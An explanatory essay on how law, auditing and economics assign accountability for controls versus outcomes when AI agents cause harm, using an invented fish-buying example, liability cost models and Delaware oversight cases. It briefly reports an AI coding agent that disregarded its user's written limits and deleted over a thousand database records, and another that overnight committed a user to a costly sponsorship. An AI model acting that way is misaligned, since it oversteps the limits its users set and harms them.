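# Accountability for controls and accountability for outcomes when AI agents cause harm

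## What it means to answer for controls and to answer for results

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running code or making payments, with little or no approval of each step. Companies that use agents also use controls, which are measures intended to prevent, detect or limit harm. These include permission limits, logs, tests and human reviewers. When an agent causes harm anyway, people can ask the company whether the required controls were in place and running. Having to answer that question is control-existence accountability. Outcome accountability is having to answer for the harm itself, regardless of which controls were running. Laws and organisations often assign the two kinds of accountability to different people, and sometimes proof that the controls were running ends the inquiry into the harm.

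Suppose a food distributor lets an agent buy its fish. No order may exceed €50,000, and the agent logs each one. Every evening, before the orders go out, a purchasing manager signs off on the batch from a summary that gives the number of orders and confirms that none exceeds the limit. One day, because of a faulty demand forecast, the agent prepares 240 orders of €48,000 each, for a total of about €11.5 million. The distributor has neither buyers nor freezers for that much fish. The log is complete, every order is under the limit, and the manager signed off. The distributor cannot pay its bills, and a small fish farm that borrowed money to fill its share of the orders goes unpaid.

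### Four questions about a control

We can ask whether a control existed, whether it ran, whether it was effective (that is, reduced the harm it was meant to reduce), and whether the result was acceptable. The €50,000 limit existed and ran, but it was not effective and the result was not acceptable. The limit was meant to stop ruinous purchases, and a cap on each order cannot do that when nothing caps the total. An inspector who checks only that someone configured the limit and that no order exceeded it will find nothing wrong.

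A company's controls and its results can deserve different judgments in other ways. A company with no controls may be lucky for years. A terrible result can also follow an effective control, because a control can reduce a harm without eliminating it. A spending cap that stops nine out of ten ruinous orders is a good cap, even though the tenth order still ruins somebody.

With AI agents, it can be hard even to establish whether a control ran. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case from Fortune in which an investor spent days building software with a coding agent from Replit. He set limits and wrote the key ones in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executive records from his database. His written limits existed, but the agent could read them and then disregard them. Unlike a permission limit enforced by other software,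 such an instruction has no separate moment of operation, and it is not obvious what evidence would show that it was "running".

### What auditors certify

Financial auditors have treated these questions separately for nearly two decades. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies in the United States, and its *AS 2201* (2007) covers the controls meant to keep serious errors and fraud out of the accounts. To test a control's design effectiveness, an auditor asks whether it would meet its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. To test its operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether it runs as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. A design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if a control would miss its objective even when it runs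 exactly as intended. The distributor's €50,000 limit has the second problem.

The requirement of authority and competence is important for human sign-offs. The purchasing manager saw a count of orders but no total. If the manager also had no power to stop the agent, an auditor could find the sign-off deficient in operation even though the manager signed every evening. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising agents, sets a similar standard: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. It criticizes companies for often treating users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise.

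Auditors judge results separately from controls. The PCAOB prescribes one opinion on whether the accounts are fairly stated and another on whether the controls were effective, and the two can differ. A company can have a "material weakness", meaning a reasonable possibility that its controls will miss a material error, even if its accounts contain no such error. The auditor may not infer from clean accounts that a control works and has to test it directly. But if the auditor finds a material error that the company's controls would have missed, that is an indicator of a material weakness. Bad results are therefore evidence against the controls, though good results prove little about them, and an investigator of an AI incident has no reason to treat results differently.

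Technology suppliers more often show their customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, for which an independent accountant examines the supplier's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The accounting firm Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* describes a type 1 report as an assessment of the design and implementation of controls at one point in time. A type 2 report also assesses whether the controls operated effectively over a period, typically six to eighteen months.

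A clean type 2 report is useful, but it covers less than many readers assume. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls provided reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own service commitments and system requirements. The opinion does not address whether those commitments were the ones a customer needed. It also covers only the controls in the supplier's description of its system, as the auditor states in QuesTek's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025), so it can miss a danger that nobody thought to address. Assurance about the past also may not hold in the future. The PCAOB requires even a favourable report on financial controls to include a warning that the controls may fail to prevent or detect errors, and that changed conditions may make them inadequate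 later. For an AI agent, conditions change if, for example, the supplier swaps the underlying model between two audits.

None of this moves the risk to the auditor or the supplier. A 2016 article in the Journal of Accountancy states that obtaining such a report helps a customer assess risk but does not relieve the customer of responsibility for it. KPMG's *SOC 2* likewise states that management remains accountable to its board, shareholders, regulators and customers for tasks it delegates.

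### Blame, accountability and liability

Someone described as "responsible" for a harm may be morally responsible, accountable or legally liable. A person is morally responsible when others can fairly blame her for the harm. She is accountable when she has to answer to somebody for it, by explaining what happened and accepting the consequences. A chief executive may be accountable to the board for an agent she never saw, even if she did nothing blameworthy. A person or organisation is legally liable when a court or regulator can make them pay or punish them. The liable party may be the developer (the organisation that builds the AI model or system) or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its work).

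The basis of liability determines how much the controls matter. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If the fish farm sued for negligence, it would have to argue that a reasonable distributor would have capped the total, which is an argument about the quality of a control. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to connect the harm to the defendant's product or activity, but good controls are not in themselves a defense.

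A compliance defence removes or reduces liability when the defendant shows that it had the required or reasonable controls. The distributor would escape liability if it only had to show that its controls existed, but not if it had to show that they were effective. Lawmakers can also use a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it, to decide which party loses when evidence is missing. These rules also give companies different reasons to spend money on safety, the subject of the next section.

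### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm that no person or organisation can fairly or legally be made to answer for. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (2004) by Andreas Matthias, then at the computing centre of the University of Kassel. The paper's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
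2. With ordinary machines, control follows the operating manual. If the machine behaves as specified, the operator answers for what it does, and if it departs from the specification, the manufacturer does. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is.
3. A machine that learns in use breaks this arrangement, because its behaviour depends partly on what it meets after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer cannot predict it. Where the machine learns by trial and error, mistakes are a condition of the learning, so a better programmer could not simply have removed them.
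4. The operator cannot always step in, since the machine may have more information than she does or act too fast for her to follow. In other cases supervision would cost too much.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the work.

For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. In one of the article's examples, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach an optimum, but it cannot predict what the elevator will do on a particular afternoon.

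In a footnote, Matthias grants that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such elevators without properly warning of the dangers. This concession deserves more than a footnote, because it shifts the question from the machine's action, which nobody chose, to someone's decision to sell or deploy the machine. At the distributor, someone chose to let an agent buy fish with no cap on the total, even though nobody chose the 240 orders. Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article, but his premise about control concerns when blame is fair, and strict liability does not rest on that premise. Even if his argument succeeds for blame, a legislature can still decide who pays for the harm.

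An older difficulty, the "problem of many hands", arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to allocate responsibility among them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described it in a 1980 article on public officials. Many people contributed to the fish order: whoever built the forecast, whoever set the limit, whoever designed the manager's summary, the agent's developer, and the executive who approved the project. Each may have done an ordinary job. The problem does not depend on machine learning, and a deployer that divides its controls among five departments can produce it with very simple software.

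### Königs's doubt

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, sets aside the problem of many hands and asks whether responsibility gaps caused by a system's autonomy should worry anyone. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame, and the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. If gaps exist, they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. People who believe in gaps therefore need to explain what conduct the machine's autonomy does excuse, and Königs thinks they have not done so.

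Königs uses the same point to answer the fear that responsibility gaps would leave developers and operators with no reason to be careful. Careless people can still face blame, compensation claims and punishment, so the incentive to take care remains. He also separates blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a moral duty to compensate the victim, and from legal liability, which depends on each country's law and can change. It may be just to make someone compensate a victim even when it would be unjust to blame them.

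In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), the philosopher Marc Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, so nobody who understands the words can be indifferent to one. This seems to settle little, because Königs had already said that if the definition includes an appropriate demand for someone to answer, his claim becomes that such gaps do not exist.

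His closing concession does more damage to the optimism. With a new and unpredictable technology, it is hard to say what due care requires, and people will sometimes get more blame than they deserve and sometimes less. He sees this as a problem of knowledge, since someone may be responsible even if others fail to identify them. But a deployer that expects courts to miss its carelessness has much the same incentive to spend less on care as one whose carelessness the law excuses. If courts and regulators fall back on what they can easily verify, such as whether a log exists, the deployer has reason to spend its money on logs.

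### Nobody answers, the wrong person answers, or nobody pays

Separating accountability for controls from accountability for outcomes can lead to three failures. In the simplest, nobody answers for the harm. Every department at the distributor shows that its control was running, the developer shows that the agent worked as documented, and under a negligence rule the fish farm bears its own loss unless it can prove that somebody was careless.

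In another, the wrong person answers. The distributor dismisses the purchasing manager, whose signature is on the batch. Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a human who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Whoever decided to leave the total uncapped learns nothing from the dismissal, though from outside it can look like accountability working well because someone was named and punished.

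The right party can also answer for the harm without the victim getting any money. The distributor may admit that it owes the farm for the fish but be insolvent, or a regulator may fine it for poor oversight and the fine goes to the state. Königs's argument about incentives doesn't solve this problem, because a farm with an unpaid loan needs a solvent defendant, an insurer or a compensation fund, however blameworthy the distributor was.

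### How agents may widen the gaps

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that current agents make these failures more likely. By "fluid agency" they mean behaviour that is stochastic (the same task can take a different path each time), dynamic (it changes as the user and system interact) and adaptive (the system picks up preferences that nobody stated). They argue that liability law works as long as either the user controls the output or the developer can foresee the uses and harms, and that fluid agency weakens both conditions at once. The user wrongly believes they control work that is too complex to check, nobody can separate the human's contributions from the machine's, and the agent moves into tasks its developer didn't plan for.

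Besides the responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone, Mukherjee and Chang identify an "enterprise responsibility gap", in which an organisation profits from an agent's actions but escapes liability for the harm. Employers ordinarily answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, but an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot be an employee under this rule. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a hiring agent that develops discriminatory patterns nobody intended. The example fits poorly, because they also note that US anti-discrimination law already makes employers liable for algorithmic tools with discriminatory effects, even when a vendor built the tool. Where a statute attaches liability to the use of a tool, the organisation is liable without anyone having to trace the cause. The gap is more plausible for harms that no such statute covers.

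Their scepticism about logs is also too broad. They argue that a log records inputs and outputs but cannot show how the system turned one into the other or where an idea came from. That is a serious obstacle in a dispute over authorship, which takes up much of their article, but it matters less for the fish orders. The distributor's log would show whose agent placed the orders, under what limits and with whose signature, and a court could decide a good deal from that without knowing where the idea of 240 orders came from.

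Mukherjee and Chang propose placing liability on whoever was best able to manage the risk beforehand, instead of searching for the origin of the harm. In high-impact fields, that may mean strict liability for developers and wider liability for the organisations that deploy agents. For widespread smaller harms, they suggest no-fault compensation schemes like the American one for vaccine injuries, which would at least get victims paid. But they would also reduce liability for organisations that can demonstrate good practice in risk assessment, testing, monitoring and oversight. With this compliance defence, courts would again have to choose between asking whether controls existed and asking whether they worked. If a court accepted logs, limits and sign-offs as good practice, the distributor would have a respectable case.

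## How liability rules change what a company spends on safety

Mukherjee and Chang would reduce the liability of companies that can demonstrate good practice. How this reduction affects safety depends on which safety measures those companies would have bought without it, as a small example with invented numbers can show.

A firm runs an AI agent that has a 4% chance, over a year, of making a serious error that would cost other people $10 million. For $50,000 the firm can install visible controls, such as permission limits, logs and a sign-off procedure, which cut the chance by one percentage point. For $100,000 it can take hidden precautions, which outsiders cannot verify and which cut the chance by two more points. For example, experienced engineers might read the agent's past runs and look for harmless-looking actions that add up to a harmful one, as the 240 fish orders did. The firm wants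 to minimise the total of what it spends on safety and the damages it expects to pay.

| What the firm buys | Spending on safety | Chance of error | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 4% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Visible controls only | $50,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $350,000 |
| Hidden care only | $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Both | $150,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $250,000 |

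Society does best when the firm buys both the visible controls and the hidden care, because each dollar spent on either prevents two dollars of expected harm. The only difference between them is that the firm can prove it had the controls.

### Paying for the harm or proving the controls

Under strict liability the firm pays $10 million whenever the error happens. Its expected costs equal the totals in the last column, so it buys both measures. The court has to measure the harm but does not need to know how the firm ran its agent. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory of accident law, counts this as an advantage of strict liability. A firm that pays for all the harm will take any precaution that costs less than it saves, including ones a court could never see.

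Suppose instead that the firm owes nothing if it can prove that it had the visible controls. It then buys only those controls, for $50,000. Adding hidden care would raise its costs to $150,000 and gain it nothing, while buying neither would leave it expecting to pay $400,000. The chance of an error is 3%, and victims bear an expected loss of $300,000 that they cannot recover from anyone. Compared with strict liability, the firm is $200,000 better off and the victims are $300,000 worse off.

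An ordinary negligence rule has the same result if the court cannot observe hidden care. In Shavell's model, the court compares what the firm did with a standard of due care, which cannot include precautions the court is unable to check. If the court could check both measures, it would require both, and the firm would comply, since spending $150,000 and avoiding liability is cheaper than paying $350,000 for visible controls plus damages. The weakness of a compliance defence is therefore that the court checks too few precautions. US courts and agencies typically judge a firm's care only by whether it had internal compliance structures in place, according to *Organizational Misconduct*, a law article on corporate liability.

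Even if a court could see everything, a negligence rule could still lead a firm to run an agent that costs society more than it brings in. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, points out that a careful driver under a negligence rule doesn't pay for the pedestrians he hits despite his care, so he will go for a drive on a whim. Suppose the agent brings in $200,000 a year, but running it with both measures costs society $250,000. Under strict liability the firm bears that full cost, so it switches the agent off. Under a perfect negligence rule the firm pays only the $150,000 for safety and keeps the agent running. With the complete defence it would run an agent that brought in as little as $60,000.

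Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper shows that the opponents can be right even if teachers respond strongly to money. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for the same person's time. Sometimes a flat wage is best.

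A compliance defence resembles the bonus for test scores, because it rewards only the part of safety that others can measure. Harm is a noisy measure of safety, since even a careless firm gets through most years without an accident, but it also depends on the care that others can't see.

### How large a discount is too large

A legislature could offer a partial discount instead of a complete defence. Let visible controls reduce damages by a share r, so that a firm with those controls pays (1 − r) × $10 million after an error. Its expected costs are:

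- with visible controls only, $50,000 + $300,000 × (1 − r);
- with both measures, $150,000 + $100,000 × (1 − r).

Hidden care costs the firm $100,000 and reduces its expected damages by $200,000 × (1 − r), so the firm buys both measures only if r is below one half. A $100,000 precaution that removes a 2% chance of a payment saves the firm money only if the payment is more than $5 million.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. At a 40% discount, the firm buys both measures, and victims' expected uncompensated loss is $40,000. At a 60% discount, the firm drops the hidden care, the chance of an error triples, and the expected uncompensated loss rises to $180,000.

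The threshold of one half comes from the numbers invented for this example. In general, the firm buys hidden care only if the discount r is below 1 − c/B, where c is the cost of that care and B is the expected harm it prevents. If hidden care cost $150,000, it would still prevent more harm than it cost, but the firm wouldn't buy it at any discount above 25%. A legislature that wants to choose a safe r therefore has to estimate the cost and benefit of precautions that outsiders can't observe. The discount also brings no benefit in this example, because the firm would have bought the visible controls under strict liability anyway.

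### Firms that cannot pay

The firm described so far can pay for the harm it causes, but many firms cannot. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a finding that about 36% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes in the United States between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. AI agents could make it worse, because a small company can run an agent whose errors cost far more than the company is worth.

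Suppose the firm has assets of $4 million. If an error causes $10 million in harm, the firm loses all $4 million and victims are not compensated for the remaining $6 million. The table shows the firm's expected costs under strict liability, and then with a $100,000 fine for missing visible controls. A regulator inspects every firm and collects the fine whether or not an error has happened.

| What the firm buys | Strict liability | Strict liability and the fine |
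|---|---|---|
| Neither | $160,000 | $260,000 |
| Visible controls only | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Hidden care only | $180,000 | $280,000 |
| Both | $190,000 | $190,000 |

Under strict liability alone, this firm buys neither measure. Visible controls cost $50,000 but would save it only one per cent of $4 million, or $40,000. Hidden care also saves the firm less than it costs. As before, a firm buys both measures if it has more than $5 million at stake and neither if it has less. (Money spent on safety also leaves the firm with slightly less to lose, as Shavell notes, but here this changes no figure by more than $2,000.) The chance of an error stays at 4%, and victims bear an expected $240,000 in losses that they can't recover.

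With the fine, the firm buys the visible controls. A fine of just over $10,000 would have been enough if an inspection were certain, and a fine of $100,000 is enough as long as the chance of one is above 10%. But no fine for missing controls will get this firm to buy hidden care, because once it has the controls it pays no fine, and hidden care still costs it $20,000 more than it saves.

Arlen and Kraakman explain that an extra penalty after the harm has little effect on a firm if the damages will already use up all its assets, so the government may have to inspect firms and penalise missing safety measures before any harm occurs. A $100,000 fine due only after an error would not change the $4 million firm's behaviour.

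A discount on damages is a weak substitute for the fine. The firm can pay at most $4 million, so reducing a $10 million claim to $5 million doesn't change what it pays. The discount would have to exceed about 63% before the firm would buy the visible controls. A complete defence would lead the firm to buy them and would have the same effect on safety as the fine, but victims would then receive nothing after an error instead of $4 million.

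Regulators know less than firms do about each firm's risk. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a regulator knows only how risk varies across firms and must set one standard for all of them. Some firms then spend too much on safety. For an agent that could cause at most $2 million of harm, the visible controls would cost $50,000 and prevent only $20,000 of expected harm, but the fine would make its owner buy them anyway. More dangerous firms spend too little if they only meet the standard. Liability leads some of them to exceed it, so the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability.

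In Shavell's model, using both a standard and liability is usually best, unless firms have so little to lose, or are so unlikely to be sued, that liability never leads any of them to exceed the standard. This is true of the $4 million firm, which would buy the same controls because of the fine alone. Its victims still receive $4 million through liability, but the model does not count this as a benefit because it adds up only the costs of care and harm.

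Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. A small company usually knows its own agent better than a regulator does, which favours liability, but its limited assets favour regulation because it may be unable to pay for the harm its agent causes.

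### When good records make a firm easier to sue

A rich firm in the example needs no fine, because strict liability already leads it to buy both measures. This assumes that a control affects the chance of an error but not the chance that the firm has to pay for it, an assumption that is doubtful for logs.

To show what happens without this assumption, Arlen and Kraakman imagine a company whose employees sometimes break the law. If the company does not monitor them, five employees offend and the authorities have a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the company expects to pay one fine. If it does monitor them, only three offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. The company will therefore not monitor, however large the fine is, even though monitoring would prevent two of the five offences.

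The same can happen with an agent's logs. Suppose again that the firm can pay in full, but that victims can trace only 60% of errors to it without the visible controls and all of them with the controls. Under strict liability, its expected costs are $240,000 with neither measure, $220,000 with hidden care only, $350,000 with visible controls only and $250,000 with both. The firm therefore chooses hidden care without the logs, since that costs least. A fine of more than $30,000 for missing controls, on top of full liability for the harm, would make buying both the cheapest option again.

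Agents produce long, branching chains of events, and in *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the log of the interaction between user and agent as their main evidence. In one case Yao discusses, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. To decide who should bear that cost, a court needs a record of what the user asked for and what the agent agreed to. But if courts rely on logs, a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep less detailed ones.

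Monitoring may also deter less than it does in the company Arlen and Kraakman describe, where employees know that they may be caught. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. A firm under strict liability has a reason of its own to keep a log if the log lets it catch errors early, but not if the log only helps people reconstruct an error afterwards.

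Arlen and Kraakman propose holding the firm liable separately for the harm and for its own failure to monitor, investigate or report. A firm that performs these duties still pays for the harm, and a firm that neglects them pays more. They rely on strict liability for most preventive measures, because the firm knows best which ones work, and use duties for monitoring, which courts can often check. Courts can verify the use of a tape recorder more easily than human effort, a difference that roughly matches the one between visible controls and hidden care. Their analysis concerns deliberate wrongdoing by employees, but they argue that its basic structure also applies to accidents where the law imposes strict liability.

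I think this arrangement is a better model for AI agents than a discount, because it gives controls a legal role without letting a company use them to excuse the harm.

The penalty for missing controls can still make errors more likely when the same people do both kinds of safety work, as in the situation Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse. Suppose the visible controls take up so much of the engineers' time that adding hidden care to them costs $220,000 instead of $100,000. Hidden care alone then has the lowest total cost to society, $300,000, and a rich firm under strict liability will choose it. A $100,000 fine for missing controls raises the firm's cost of that choice to $400,000. The firm switches to visible controls alone, at a total of $350,000, and the chance of an error rises from 2% to 3%.

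Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A company could have one team handle logs and permissions and another handle the safety work that is hard to measure. Logs and permissions would then not take engineers' time away from that work, but the company would still need a reason to pay for the second team, and the fine doesn't give it one.

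### What compulsory insurance repairs

The $4 million firm will not choose to insure against the full $10 million. If it takes no precautions, a fair premium is $400,000, while its own expected loss without insurance is only $160,000. Most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A law requiring full cover ensures that victims are compensated, provided the insurer can pay.

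Insurance's effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can observe both visible controls and hidden care, it lowers the firm's premium by $100,000 for the controls and by $200,000 for the care, so the firm buys both. If the insurer can observe only the visible controls, it charges $300,000 to any firm that has them. Hidden care then costs the firm $100,000 without reducing its premium, so the firm buys only the visible controls. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take less care when the insurer can't observe it.

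Compulsory insurance can make a somewhat richer firm less safe. With assets of $7 million and no insurance, a firm under strict liability has enough to lose that it buys both measures. If the law makes it buy full cover, it drops the care its insurer cannot see and its chance of an error triples, although its victims now receive full compensation. For this reason, Shavell concludes that requiring insurance helps most when insurers can observe precautions, and that forbidding it can increase care when they cannot.

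A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself, can make some firms take hidden care again. The $7 million firm would do so if it had to pay the first $6 million and the insurer paid victims the remaining $4 million. The $4 million firm would also need a deductible above $5 million, which it cannot pay.

An insurer also cannot learn much from a firm's record. A firm with a 3% chance of an error each year has about a 74% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 90% for a firm with a 1% chance.

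Shavell discusses other responses to firms that cannot pay. A law could bar firms with less than $5 million from running such agents, but it would also stop some firms whose agents are worth more than the harm they risk. The law could instead hold a richer party liable if that party has some control over the risk, as when a large contractor is liable for harm caused by a small subcontractor. For an AI agent, that party might be the developer, if it can make the agent safer or refuse to supply a careless deployer.

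### Untraceable harm, mistaken courts and useful agents

Strict liability looks good in the basic example partly because the example assumes that victims always identify the firm and courts always get the damages right. If victims succeed in only 40% of cases, a rich firm expects to pay $4 million per error, so it buys neither measure, just like the firm with $4 million in assets. Shavell proposes dividing damages by the chance of success, which here means awarding $25 million, but this restores the incentive only for firms with at least $25 million in assets.

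Giving firms the right incentive to spend on safety is even harder when several firms' agents might have caused the same loss. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss, so a firm that is always 40% likely to be the cause never pays. Under proportional liability it would pay 40% of the loss in every such case, and Shavell shows that this can give it the right incentive. But the court has to know how risky the firm's conduct was, including precautions that are hard to observe. If the court uses market share instead, a safer firm pays as much as a riskier one with the same share.

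Courts can also misjudge precautions. In Shavell's model, uncertainty about how a court will assess care often leads firms to take too much of it, to avoid being wrongly found negligent. With a compliance defence, the extra care may consist of paperwork. Suppose a court wrongly rejects the defence in 30% of cases, and better documentation would reduce this to 5%. A firm with visible controls would pay up to $75,000 for the documentation, more than it paid for the controls, even if the documentation made nobody safer. It would still not spend $100,000 on hidden care, because that would save it only $60,000.

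Under strict liability, excessive damages can lead a firm to shut down a useful agent. An agent that brings in $300,000 a year is worth running, because the total cost with both measures is $250,000. But if courts award $20 million for a $10 million harm, a firm that can pay expects costs of $350,000 and switches the agent off. The same can happen with accurate damages if much of the agent's benefit goes to people who don't pay the firm for it. Full compensation also gives victims less reason to protect themselves. The fish farm, for example, might have phoned the distributor before borrowing money to fill an unusually large order. The usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims.

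Lawsuits are expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on administration for every dollar that victims receive. At a dollar for each dollar, delivering the $100,000 that victims can expect under strict liability would cost another $100,000. That would raise the total to $350,000, the same as under the complete defence if nobody litigated over the defence. But people would litigate over it, and disputes about whether a firm took enough care tend to cost more per case than disputes about harm alone. The average may also be a poor guide to a single $10 million claim, because about half of American tort litigation concerns car accidents.

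## Delaware oversight duties: directors answer for having a system

The last section's examples treated the firm as one person who made the decisions and paid for them. In a real company, directors and officers make the decisions, while shareholders bear most of the cost when the company pays damages or a fine. The law of the state where the company is incorporated determines whether directors and officers also answer personally for a harm. Roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make an honest effort to learn whether the company is obeying the law and controlling its most serious risks.

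### Who sues, and who gets the money

Shareholders enforce this duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) arose from two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX airliner. Judge Morgan Zurn explained that the primary victims were the people who died and their families. The suit concerned only the billions of dollars that the crashes also cost Boeing and its investors. Because the company suffered that loss, the claim and any money the directors pay belong to the company.

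Victims have to sue under other law, such as negligence or product liability. If the directors of the fish distributor had to pay damages for poor oversight, they would pay the distributor, not the unpaid fish farm. The farm might get a share if the distributor were bankrupt, because the money would then be available to the distributor's creditors.

A board normally decides whether the company should sue. Shareholders who want to take over that decision must give specific reasons why the board can't make it impartially, for example that most of the directors are likely to be liable themselves. They must do this before they can question witnesses, though they can ask for the company's books and records, so their case depends heavily on the minutes of board meetings. The leading rulings described below mostly decided whether a suit could continue, and for that purpose the judges assumed that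 the shareholders' factual allegations were true.

### Why carelessness is not enough

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to set up a system to uncover employee wrongdoing. The Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, read that ruling narrowly in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders of a health-care company had accused its directors of failing to notice that employees were making illegal payments for patient referrals. The court said directors must assure themselves that the company has a reasonable system for reporting such problems, but that only a "sustained or systematic" failure of oversight would make them liable. Lawyers call suits over failed oversight Caremark claims.

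Justice Holland's opinion in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) set out two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- **No system:** they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls.
- **Ignored warnings:** they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so missed or disregarded problems that needed their attention.

Either way, the shareholders must show what the courts call bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

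The directors in *Stone* won even though their company's controls were bad. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, failed to report suspicious transactions by two men who were running a Ponzi scheme, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. A federal agency found that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate oversight by the board and management, and the Court of Chancery thought it "beyond question" that the controls had been inadequate. But the directors had appointed an officer to run the programme, the bank had a compliance department of nineteen people, and a board committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The shareholders conceded that no warnings had reached the board.

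Holland reasoned that liability requires bad faith because oversight belongs to a director's duty of loyalty. A director who tries to supervise but does it badly is still trying to serve the company, while one who knowingly neglects supervision is not. Directors also owe a duty of care, and Delaware lets a company's charter excuse them from paying damages for breaching it, even through gross negligence. A charter can't excuse bad faith. AmSouth's charter had such a clause, which prevents shareholders who prove only carelessness from recovering damages from the directors.

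### The ice cream maker whose board heard nothing

For years after *Stone*, directors of a company with some compliance programme could expect to win oversight suits. Chief Justice Strine's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made that less certain. The case arose from a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and had to accept a private investment that diluted shareholders' stakes.

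Blue Bell's controls included a sanitation manual, written procedures for complaints, contamination tests by an outside laboratory, and visits from government inspectors. Some of these controls detected the danger. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014, and management knew about them. The board's minutes for 2014 record one discussion of sanitation, in which an executive reported that an outside audit had gone well.

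The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because it thought the shareholder was challenging the effectiveness of Blue Bell's controls, not their existence. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine pointed out that the controls all operated below the board. No board committee dealt with food safety, the directors had no schedule for discussing it, and nobody required management to report bad results to the board. When a company sells almost nothing except ice cream, a board that makes no effort to learn whether the ice cream is safe may be acting in bad faith. Compliance with food regulations did not show that the board had made this effort, only that management was following routine requirements.

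But Strine did not disagree with the lower court about effectiveness. He wrote that the court was not examining after the fact how well a board's system worked, and that directors have wide discretion over its design as long as they try to put a reasonable one in place. After *Marchand*, directors have to show that a control existed in the boardroom as well as on the factory floor, but they still do not have to show that it worked.

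### Boeing before and after its settlement

The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down, and Boeing had told pilots and regulators too little about the software. A federal regulator certified Boeing's planes, and Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, but the Safety Review Board had no way to report to the directors. The directors' audit committee and an annual review of the company's main risks focused on production and finance, and no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. Employees' safety complaints sometimes reached senior managers but never the directors.

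About a week after the first crash, the chief executive emailed the directors that the company believed the 737 MAX fleet was safe. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines and pilots about the software, he told the directors that the report was wrong. The shareholders alleged that the board accepted these messages without starting its own inquiry. Zurn held that they had adequately pleaded both kinds of claim: that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety, and that it ignored the warning from the first crash. She dismissed the claim against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of pursuing it.

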